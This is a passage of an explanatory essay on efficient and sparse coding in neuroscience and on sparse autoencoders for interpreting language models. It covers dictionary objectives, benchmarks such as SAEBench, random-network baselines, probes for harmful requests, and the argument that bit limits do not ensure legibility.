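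The redundancy in images comes mostly from dependence, because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. Atick reports measurements in which the power of natural scenes falls as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency (how finely a pattern repeats). Removing the correlations, which engineers call whitening, means flattening this spectrum with a filter that amplifies each frequency in proportion to f.

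Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, argue that the retina whitens its input only as far as noise permits. Light arrives as randomly timed photons, which adds noise of equal power at every frequency. Suppose the signal has 100 times the power of the noise at one cycle per degree of visual angle. The two are then equal at ten cycles per degree, and beyond that a whitening filter would mostly amplify noise. With a quarter of the light, the ratio at one cycle per degree falls to 25, and signal and noise are equal at five cycles per degree.

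The best filter therefore boosts intermediate spatial frequencies and suppresses high ones. In dim light it averages over wider areas, which leaves neighbouring outputs correlated. Atick explains that some redundancy has to stay because it distinguishes signal from noise. He and Redlich used this theory to predict how human contrast sensitivity changes with the light level, and compared their predictions with data from human observers.

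### What decorrelation leaves undecided

Whitening doesn't determine what any unit stands for. Let x be the input, with its mean subtracted, and C its covariance matrix. The code z = C^(−1/2) x has uncorrelated units of equal variance, so its covariance matrix is the identity, I. Now apply any rotation Q to get z′ = Qz. The new covariance is

Q I Qᵀ = Q Qᵀ = I

and the rotated units are just as uncorrelated. If the input is Gaussian, uncorrelated units are also fully independent, so every rotation gives an equally good code. The sum of squared activities stays the same too, and an energy limit wouldn't settle the matter.

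Suppose that temperature and wind speed, suitably rescaled, were independent Gaussian variables. A unit for each would be an ideal code. So would one unit for (temperature + wind)/√2 and another for (temperature − wind)/√2, although only the first pair has obvious names. (Rotation is one case of a broader problem, that reversible recoding leaves information unchanged.)

Atick models scenes as Gaussian because that assumes nothing beyond pairwise correlations. He thinks this model is enough for the retina but not for the cortex. *Redundancy reduction as the basis for visual signal processing* (Redlich, 1992) likewise found that the best linear code removes only pairwise correlations, and that dividing an input into its parts requires nonlinear maps. A theory can favor one rotation over another only if the inputs aren't Gaussian and its objective changes when the axes rotate.

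### Sparse coding and edges

Bruno Olshausen and David Field supplied both in 1996. They described each patch of a natural photograph, I, as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ with activities aᵢ, and minimised

Σ over pixels (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, S is a penalty such as |a|, and λ sets its strength. The penalty favours explanations with a few active patterns over those with many weakly active ones.

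The learned patterns resembled edges, although nothing in the objective specified edges. Each covered a small area and had a definite orientation, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) notes that assuming the activities are Gaussian, which amounts to penalising a² instead, gives patterns that spread over more of the patch.

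An example with two independent factors and two units shows the reason. One code gives each factor its own unit, and the other rotates the axes by 45 degrees. In the table, a code's resource use is the average of |a₁| + |a₂|.

| How the factors behave | Cost with separate units | Cost with mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Usually absent (each is 1 or −1 a tenth of the time, otherwise 0) | 0.20 | 0.27 |
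| Gaussian with variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Spread evenly between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A sparsity penalty favours giving each factor its own unit when the factors are usually absent, makes no difference when they are Gaussian, and favours units that mix factors when their values are spread evenly over a range. Edges fit the first case, since most places in a photograph don't contain an edge at any given angle.

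An edge unit, however, combines at least three factors rather than one, since it responds to a certain angle at a certain place and scale. People find it readable because they have a word for that combination.

Efficient coding in its basic form also treats all information as equally worth keeping. Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby, in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007), sought alternatives that were "not completely agnostic about the value of information". Matthew Chalk, Olivier Marre and Gašper Tkačik took this further in 2018 with a version of the information bottleneck. Their objective rewards information about the stimulus at a chosen moment, past or future, and penalizes information about the stimulus history.

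When noise is low, the best code for representing the past always removes correlations. The best code for prediction may remove or strengthen them, depending on the stimulus. On naturalistic movies, codes for the two goals also differed in sparsity and sensitivity to motion. So several quite different codes can be called "efficient", and only some of them produce sparse activity.

### Energy and non-negative firing

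Whittington and colleagues start from two constraints on any neuron: it can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. In their model, each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of the underlying factors plus a baseline, z = Me + b. The baseline must be high enough to keep the rate from going below zero.

If two independent factors are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, a neuron that follows one of them with a weight of 1 needs a baseline of 1. A neuron that mixes them with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 has a signal of the same variance but needs a baseline of 1.4, because both factors can simultaneously take the values that most reduce its rate. For two neurons, the average energy (the sum of squared rates) is 2.67 if each follows a separate factor and 4.59 if both mix them.

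In general, with the lowest sufficient baselines, the energy is

(1 + a²/σ²) V + a² Σⱼ Σ_{k≠l} |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

where V is the total variance of the neurons, and the factors have variance σ² and range from −a to a. The last term is zero only if every neuron has at most one nonzero weight, which means one factor per neuron. The theorem requires independent factors with equal variance and symmetric limits, a linear code, and a fixed V, so that the network can't save energy by falling silent.

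A companion theorem covers a network that receives only a linear mixture of the factors, x = De. The network must reconstruct x exactly, with output weights of a fixed total size. If the columns of D are orthogonal and have equal length, the most efficient linear code again has one factor per neuron.

The published version of this companion theorem omitted the requirement that the code be linear. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and the corrected paper includes a counterexample. The counterexample rotates two factors by 45 degrees and gives each new axis a pair of neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. None of the four neurons needs a baseline, so the energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code.

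The counterexample is stronger than that comparison suggests. Its energy equals the average squared size of the factors, which rotation doesn't change, so paired neurons on the original axes would also use exactly 2/3. Once positive and negative values can go to different neurons, the code can again be rotated without using more energy, so minimising energy no longer favours separate units over mixed ones.

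The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. With six evenly distributed factors, shallow networks developed separate units only when the researchers applied all the constraints together. In deep networks with nonlinear inputs, the early layers kept the factors mixed, while the later layers separated them. On a benchmark of synthetic images that vary in six known ways, making the units non-negative improved a standard model's separation score, and the best models combined good separation with accurate reconstruction. These results are mildly encouraging about avoiding a capability penalty, but the tasks are small and the researchers chose their factors to be independent. The theorems can't establish whether there is a penalty, because they cover only comparisons between codes that already meet the same requirement.

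Whittington's group also tried a sparsity penalty. It failed to separate the evenly distributed factors, as the values in the table would suggest, but it did separate categories, of which only one is present at a time.

### When factors can't reach their extremes together

Few real quantities are independent, but they don't have to be for linear codes of this kind to separate them. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions for separation, which depend mostly on whether the factors can take their extreme values together.

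Suppose two uncorrelated factors are encoded in separate neurons that each need a baseline of 1. A neuron that adds the factors uses fewer resources if its squared baseline is less than 1² + 1², which means a baseline below about 1.41. If both factors sometimes reach −1 at once, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, so separate neurons use fewer resources. If the sum of the factors never falls below −1.3, a baseline of 1.3 is enough, so mixing uses fewer resources.

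On a graph of the two factors, a string stretched around all the data points must enclose a circle of radius 1 for the units to separate, or an ellipse if the factors are correlated. The most extreme points matter so much that Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

In the bike-share data, temperature and hour probably occur in nearly every combination, but temperature and day length don't, because midsummer days are rarely freezing. A code limited by energy would then tend to mix temperature and day length, even though people have a separate name for each.

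Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. Removing region-position combinations at the corners of the nine-by-nine grid led to mixed units, but removing those on the diagonal did not. The mutual information between two factors is thus a poor guide to whether they will separate, because removing corners caused more mixing than correlations that kept the corners, even when both produced the same mutual information.

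The theory also fits two seemingly conflicting findings about grid cells, whose firing patterns shifted towards rewarded places in one experiment but not in another. Whittington and colleagues point out that the animals in the first experiment repeatedly ran the same paths between rewards, so location and reward no longer varied independently. In their model, grid patterns similarly align with objects that never move but not with objects that do.

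### Neurons that mix on purpose

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, don't fit any simple label. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys doing an object memory task and found that many neurons responded to nonlinear combinations of the task's variables. They could still decode each variable from the population after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it. When the monkeys made errors, the number of dimensions in the population's activity collapsed, which suggests that the mixing was useful.

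Suppose one unit signals factor a and another signals factor b, both yes-or-no. A downstream neuron that adds weighted inputs and applies a threshold can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of a and b. It can't compute "exactly one is present" or its negation. Adding a unit that fires only when both are present makes all 16 possible, since a + b − 2ab equals 1 when exactly one factor is present and 0 otherwise. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of available classifications grows exponentially with the dimensions of the code. A linear mixture adds no dimension, so it doesn't increase that number, as *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* also points out.

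This is the clearest reason in neuroscience to expect a capability penalty from single-purpose units. But the penalty depends on how simple the downstream readout is. A network with another layer can compute the missing combinations, though this requires more units.

Studies differ in how much mixing they find. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in the two regions. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found some cells selective for number or decision alone and others that combined the two. Mixing may also arise without serving a purpose. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a simulated network showed it. Dorrell's group suggests that some of the mixing in real brains comes from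 variables that can't reach their extremes together, rather than from any need for flexible classification.

### Barlow changes his mind

By 2001 Barlow thought he had been right about the importance of redundancy and wrong about compression. One reason was that the two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. Information can't increase between the nerves and the cortex, so redundancy almost certainly increases.

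Barlow's other reason also explains why a well-compressed code is hard to read. Such a code uses few units and keeps each active about half the time. Ten such units can distinguish 1,024 situations, but each is active in 512 of them, so no unit represents a particular situation. An animal therefore can't learn how often a situation occurs by tracking one unit. Barlow reports calculations in which a simple model needed about R units to count R situations reliably, far more than the log₂ R needed to tell them apart.

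Barlow concluded that brains should limit the number of active neurons rather than the total number of neurons. He had already moved in this direction in 1972, in *Single Units and Sensation*, which describes a sensory system that represents stimuli as completely as possible with the fewest active cells. Such a code can use many neurons and be redundant. Its advantage is that the redundancy appears in how often each unit fires, where it is easy to find, rather than in hidden dependences between units.

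If Barlow is right, minimizing a representation's capacity makes its units harder to interpret, while limiting activity in a high-capacity representation makes them easier to interpret. The mathematics supports him only for certain kinds of underlying factors. Sparsity separates causes that are usually absent and categories that exclude one another. Requiring non-negative rates and penalizing energy use separates factors that vary continuously, provided that the code is linear and the factors can reach their extremes together. Neither approach helps separate Gaussian factors when different units represent their positive and negative values.

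Text seems closer to the case where causes are rare, since few sentences are in French and fewer mention a bridge. That is a good reason to try sparsity on language models, as sparse autoencoders do. But some topics, styles and facts occur only in certain combinations, and an efficient unit may then represent a combination that nobody has named.

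## Sparse dictionaries: limiting how many features are active

Sparse autoencoders apply Barlow's later idea, limiting activity rather than the number of units, to a trained language model. If the model represents more features than it has neurons, through superposition, the autoencoder's much larger dictionary has room to give each feature its own entry. Researchers hope that limiting the number of active entries will make the autoencoder separate the features this way.

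### The training objective

Let x be the activation vector that one layer of the language model produces for one token. The encoder computes a strength for every entry, and the decoder adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, which is a direction in the space of activations, and b and c are learned offsets. The usual objective has the same form as Olshausen and Field's:

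‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The second term, called the L1 penalty, charges for the total strength of the active entries.

Penalizing the strength of active entries is only a stand-in for limiting their number, and it also makes them too weak. Suppose one entry of length 1 could rebuild an activation perfectly at strength a. At strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so training leaves the entry too weak by λ/2.

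Gao and colleagues (2024) avoid this with a top-k rule. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is only the reconstruction error. This fixes the number of active entries directly, and it gave more accurate reconstructions than the L1 penalty at the same sparsity. A drawback is that every token gets exactly k entries, however simple or complicated it is.

Some later designs let the number of active entries vary by token. BatchTopK fixes only the average across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which an entry stays off. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries together. The small inner ones have to rebuild the activations on their own, so they tend to learn broader concepts.

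A dictionary's nominal size can overstate how many features it uses, because many entries may stop firing during training. Gao's group found that up to 90% of entries stopped firing without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder when countermeasures were used.

### Why sparsity could undo superposition

If the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, x = Σ aⱼfⱼ, with more features than dimensions. The unknown strengths aⱼ then outnumber the equations, so many combinations of features would produce the same x. Sparsity gives a reason to choose a combination with few active features.

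In Elhage's toy network, the arrows for the five features point to the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector lies along its arrow. The two neighbouring arrows could produce the same vector at strength 1.62 each. The L1 penalty is 1 for the correct explanation and 3.24 for the one with two features, and a limit of one active entry rules out the second.

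An autoencoder also has to learn where the arrows point. When features are rare and independent, most activations contain few of them, so a dictionary aligned with the true features reconstructs the data with few active entries. When two features often occur together, a different dictionary may have a lower penalty. For example, two neighbouring arrows in the pentagon add up to a vector of length 1.62 that points between them. Using the two correct entries gives a penalty of 2, but a single sixth entry pointing in that direction would give a penalty of 1.62. A large dictionary has room for many such entries.

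*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on artificial activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. The paper compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles.

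When every feature was equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, with the same average sparsity, explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its entries. In a more realistic version, some features could be about 20,000 times rarer than others. All the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in this version. Top-k recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

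Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that ordinary L1 autoencoders recovered the features of an easier artificial dataset almost perfectly when the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. So sparsity can undo superposition, but the result depends heavily on how crowded the features are and how training enforces sparsity. Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has recovered the features.

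### Few entries, many bits

Even when the number of active entries is limited, they can carry a lot of information. Listing 32 entries from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits each, or 448 in total. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves log₂(32!), or about 118 bits. The choice of entries can therefore convey about 330 bits, not counting how strongly each one fires.

Each doubling of the dictionary adds 32 bits, so a dictionary of 16 million entries would raise the limit to about 650 bits. A researcher could also halve the number of active entries to 16, making the code twice as sparse by the usual measure, and still keep the limit at 330 bits by enlarging the dictionary to about 11 million entries.

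These are capacities rather than measurements. The actual information is lower because some entries fire much more often than others, and some tend to fire together.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting the bits directly. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, using the autoencoder as the code. The number of bits needed for each token is at most about

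L₀ (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the average number of active entries, B is the number of bits used for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. Sending the dictionary itself also takes bits, but that happens once and matters little for a large dataset.

One autoencoder on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 65 of 25,000 entries active per token and uses 7 bits per strength. The formula gives 1,405 bits per token for this code, and ignoring the order of the entries would reduce that to about 1,100. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its formula gives only 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. The published figure appears to come from multiplying the two numbers instead of adding them.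 The autoencoder still has the shortest code, but the comparison favors it because it loses 7% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing.

### The dictionary size that description length selects

Description length is shortest at an intermediate dictionary width, whereas sparsity alone would favor the widest possible dictionary. For a given reconstruction error, a wider dictionary needs fewer active entries, so there are fewer strengths to encode, but identifying each entry takes more bits.

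Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. The narrow dictionaries learned small fragments, and the very wide ones learned nearly whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that different digits could share. A person would probably describe a digit by its strokes, so this is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to how sampled entries looked on one simple dataset.

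The same idea limits entries for combinations of features. Suppose features A and B each occur 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one entry for each feature, or three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together. The table compares these two dictionaries when we code each entry separately.

| How often A and B occur together | Average active entries: two-entry dictionary | Average active entries: three-entry dictionary | Bits: two-entry dictionary | Bits: three-entry dictionary |
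|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time, as chance would predict | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of the time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Using the combined entry is sparser in both rows, but it gives a shorter description only when the two features usually occur together, which is also when a person might want a single word for the pair.

Unlike sparsity, description length is close to a strict information constraint. If the encoder adds no noise and the strengths are rounded, the length of the code is an upper limit on how many bits it carries about the input. But Ayonrinde and colleagues don't expect a code to be readable just because it is short. They also require independent additivity, which means that understanding several entries together should take no more than understanding each one separately. A linear decoder meets this requirement for reconstruction, since each entry adds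 its own vector to the total, but the later layers of the language model may still combine those entries in complicated ways.

### Where the cost appears

An autoencoder used only to observe a language model has no capability penalty, because the model runs exactly as before. Performance drops when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations, and the size of the drop shows how much the reconstruction leaves out. When Gao's group made this replacement in GPT-4 in 2024, the model performed as if it had been trained with 10% of its original compute.

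Their results also suggest that larger dictionaries alone won't remove this penalty. They fitted a formula for reconstruction error to autoencoders of many sizes, and one term in it doesn't depend on dictionary size. That term is about 20% of the variance with 32 active entries and about 18% with 128. The formula must fail for large enough dictionaries, since an infinitely wide one could reconstruct everything. But at practical sizes, it seems that some of the activation can't be described as a sum of a few directions, either because it is noise or because it has some other structure. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

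More recent figures use other units. Korznikov's group trained a JumpReLU autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The autoencoder explained 85% of the variance with about 160 of its 73,728 entries active. Converting the unexplained 15% into lost compute requires knowing how much the language model relies on it.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect harmful requests from the activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. When the test data resembled the training data, probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations did almost as well as probes trained on the original activations, with an AUC only 0.002 lower. On unfamiliar data the gap was 0.048, which fell to 0.039 after further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations.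 The reconstruction had apparently lost information that mattered little on familiar examples but helped the probe to generalise.

All of these measurements include entries that nobody can explain. Gao and colleagues ran a stricter test on GPT-2, replacing each entry's strength with a prediction from a simple explanation, such as "fires after this sequence of words". The model then did better than it would have if the explanations had covered only pairs of adjacent tokens. This is a low bar, although their explanations could capture only simple patterns. They also acknowledged that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

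### Readable entries from random networks

Because a dictionary can have thousands or millions of entries, researchers usually have another language model describe them. It reads passages in which an entry is active and writes a short description, such as "expressions of future deadlines". A model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the entry, and the accuracy of those predictions is the interpretability score.

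A vague description can score well. Gao's group mention a unit that responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" received a high score because it covered every case in which the unit fired, and the test did little to penalise it for also covering cases in which the unit didn't fire. Average scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme dictionary that would have an excellent average score because most of its entries represent particular word pairs, even though a small group of unreadable entries does all the real reconstruction. They recommend giving more weight to entries that fire often.

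Heap and colleagues asked whether the score would differ for a language model that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they made versions with random weights, some matching the mean and variance of the trained weights. They then trained top-k autoencoders with 32 active entries on the trained and random versions, and scored 100 entries from each.

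In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test could still produce low scores, however. When the researchers gave each token a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to nearly chance. In the smallest models, the random versions also scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

The structure probably comes from the text. Any given word is rare, so a code for text is already a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a sparse sum with the same strengths but different directions. An autoencoder can find those directions, and an entry that fires on one word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything about that word. Heap's group present this as one plausible mechanism. In their experiments, random networks also seemed to make some data sparser.

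Heap's group did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each entry's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the entries were becoming more abstract. In random models most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Earlier research on chess had also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is poor evidence that autoencoders have found what a model has learned, not that autoencoders fail to find it.

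### Benchmarks and near-random dictionaries

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond descriptions to judge dictionaries, applying eight kinds of test to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. In sparse probing, a researcher picks the entry whose activity differs most between, for example, positive and negative reviews, and checks how well that entry can classify new reviews. An editing test called RAVEL checks whether changing entries can switch the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

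Autoencoders clearly outperformed single channels of the original activations at sparse probing, where the channels had an accuracy of about 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. This supports the claim that sparse entries match human concepts better than neurons do. But better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on other tests. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other types but kept concepts separate best.

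In these results, a tighter limit did not always make a model easier to read. Fewer active entries often improved the descriptions, but RAVEL scores were best with more than 400 active entries, well above the usual range of 20 to 200, perhaps because a strict limit forces several concepts into one entry. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries raised the description scores but, in most designs, made concepts harder to isolate.

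Some of that evidence has since weakened. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests and recommended abandoning two, both of which switch off entries and measure the effect on a classifier. At some settings, their scores fell as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that training made the dictionary worse. One of these two tests had supplied part of the evidence that larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well. The rest came from a test for absorption, which Chanin did not audit. Absorption occurs when a specific entry takes over part of a general entry's role.

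The remaining tests can tell very different autoencoders apart but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. On several tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. The most reliable test was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

Korznikov's group also tested whether the benchmark scores require a learned dictionary. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values, so chance largely determined what activated each entry. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

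The third baseline scored about the same as the fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the third baseline is much less random than it sounds, because its dictionary still has a lot of freedom to learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so an entry that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

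The strictly random versions did worse on most measures. With a fixed decoder, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and its RAVEL score was about 0.6 instead of 0.73. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of entries had description scores above 0.7. Learning the dictionary therefore improves reconstruction and editing.

Sparse probing is the exception. At one sparsity level, the dictionary with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Some of its more than 70,000 entries will line up with a concept by luck. The test is also imprecise. Chanin found that, on another autoencoder for the same layer of the same model, scores from two single runs of the standard version had to differ by about 0.035 to be meaningful. The trained autoencoder and the third baseline differed by 0.03.

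### Whether the entries are useful

One way to evaluate an autoencoder without a known right answer is to test it on a practical task. Smith's team chose detecting harmful requests because they expected sparse entries to have an advantage there. An ordinary linear probe uses every activation and might learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful entries would have fewer such patterns to learn, so it should work better on unfamiliar data.

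They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, some of them disguised. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmful-looking texts were innocent because the user only wanted a word count. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent disguises that the probes had not seen.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar examples, with an AUC of 0.999. A probe that used a single dictionary entry could not fit even the training data. Probes that used several entries were nearly perfect on familiar examples but did worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

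It's hard to tell what went wrong. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would represent it poorly. Or the concepts may be simple, and the autoencoder may have failed to learn them. The team also points out that a dictionary can represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones, so sparsity doesn't necessarily make a probe more likely to rely on the real ones. These results, and similar ones from other groups, led the team to make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though not to abandon it.

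A method that usually performs worse than others can still be useful if it succeeds where they fail. To test whether this is true of sparse autoencoders, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), compared combinations of ordinary probing methods with combinations that also included probes based on autoencoders. The autoencoder probes did better on some individual datasets, but the researchers couldn't find a way of including them that gave a consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

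These tests all used concepts that the researchers had already labelled. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that autoencoders should be expected to do poorly on such tests, and that their strength is finding concepts nobody thought to label. Its examples include unnoticed factors that bias a model's outputs and unknown predictors of health outcomes.

Smith's team had a small success of this kind when they looked through the entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and similar flaws before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe's success was partly due to the autoencoder. However, Kantamneni's group found such flaws without an autoencoder, by reading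 the passages that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

The random-network results damage the case for discovery more for some purposes than for others. Someone looking for patterns in medical records can use any readable entry that reflects a real pattern, whether or not the language model uses it. Smith and colleagues note that for cleaning a dataset, the autoencoder doesn't even have to belong to the model that will learn from the data. But finding a hidden goal inside the model requires an entry that affects the model's behaviour. A clear description isn't evidence of that, so one would have to change the entry's strength and see whether the model behaves as the description implies.

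## The objection that counting bits does not measure legibility

A sceptic can accept every experiment described so far and still doubt that limiting information makes models readable, because a readable code and a scrambled version of it carry the same number of bits. A limit on bits therefore cannot favour the readable one.

### The argument from relabelling

Suppose a model passes three yes-or-no answers to its next layer, one per unit: whether it is rush hour, whether it is a weekend and whether it is raining. That makes eight possible messages. If the messages are rearranged according to a fixed table, and the next layer first undoes the rearrangement, the model's forecasts don't change. There are 40,320 such tables, and in only 48 of them does each unit still encode the answer to one of the three questions, perhaps in a different order or with yes and no reversed. In the rest, 839 out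 of every 840 tables, at least one unit encodes a mixture of answers.

None of these swaps changes the mutual information. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a message can increase what it reveals about something else. If T = f(Z), then I(X;T) ≤ I(X;Z). If f is reversible, Z can also be computed from T, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;T), and the two are equal. The same argument works for the target Y, so any reversible relabelling leaves both terms of the information bottleneck objective unchanged.

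Scrambling the units changes their legibility. A person can predict what the model will do on a wet Saturday by looking at the original units, but needs the table to do so from the scrambled ones. Yet an objective made only of I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) gives the legible code and the scrambled codes the same score. If training produces the legible code, the cause is something other than the bit count.

This argument is valid, but it applies only to how the model arranges the information it keeps. A bit limit still determines which distinctions the model drops, such as the one between the morning and evening rush, and knowing that can be useful. The problem also disappears for very short messages, since a one-bit message has only two labellings and a person can read either.

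### Efficient messages look like noise

Some people take the objection further and argue that compression makes a code harder to read. As *The Physical Limits of Communication* notes, researchers have known since Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s that a message sent with optimal efficiency looks like random noise to a receiver who doesn't know its language. Any pattern the receiver could notice would be redundancy, which the sender could have removed to shorten the message.

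Strictly, this result is about using a channel fully, not about sending few bits. A model could repeat its rush-hour answer on three units and still send only one bit, and the information bottleneck objective doesn't penalize the repetition. The variational version does, through the mismatch term in its penalty. For a given number of bits, that term is lowest when the messages, pooled over all inputs, match the reference distribution exactly. That distribution is normally independent bell-curve noise, so training pushes the pooled messages towards noise.

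But a code can look like noise and still be easy to read. Suppose two units encode the four equally likely periods of the day, one for "rush hour" and the other for "first half of the day". The units behave like independent coin tosses, with no redundancy, yet anyone who sees them next to a clock can work out what they mean. Interpretability researchers likewise see each input alongside its message, and they can also change a message and watch the output. Efficiency makes their task harder by removing the clues that an eavesdropper would rely on, but the relabelling argument is the more serious objection.

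### An apparent counterexample in pictures

*Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) seemed to refute this objection. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an input into a noisy message and then rebuilds the input from it. Its loss is the variational bottleneck's, with the input as the target. Higgins and colleagues multiplied the penalty on bits by a factor β. With β above 1, single units often came to control single properties of an image, such as the direction a face was turned, and researchers call such a code disentangled. The model was trained without labels for these properties, although Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing β by looking at the results or by using weakly labelled data.

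Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, tried to explain the effect in terms of bits. On images of a blob whose position varied horizontally and vertically, an ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four units, while a β-VAE used two. They then studied dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on a black background that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. They gave a network the true properties, each through its own noisy channel, and slowly raised the total information it could use, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 3.1 nats the rebuilt images showed only the position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

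The order makes sense, because a shape drawn in the wrong place gets nearly every pixel wrong. But the properties were in separate channels from the start, so this experiment shows which information a limited model encodes first, not why a β-VAE would give each property its own unit. Burgess and colleagues noted that the pressure to place similar images close together wouldn't by itself stop the units from rotating away from the properties. They suspected that the shape of the noise prevented this rotation, a hypothesis that turned out to be important.

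### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

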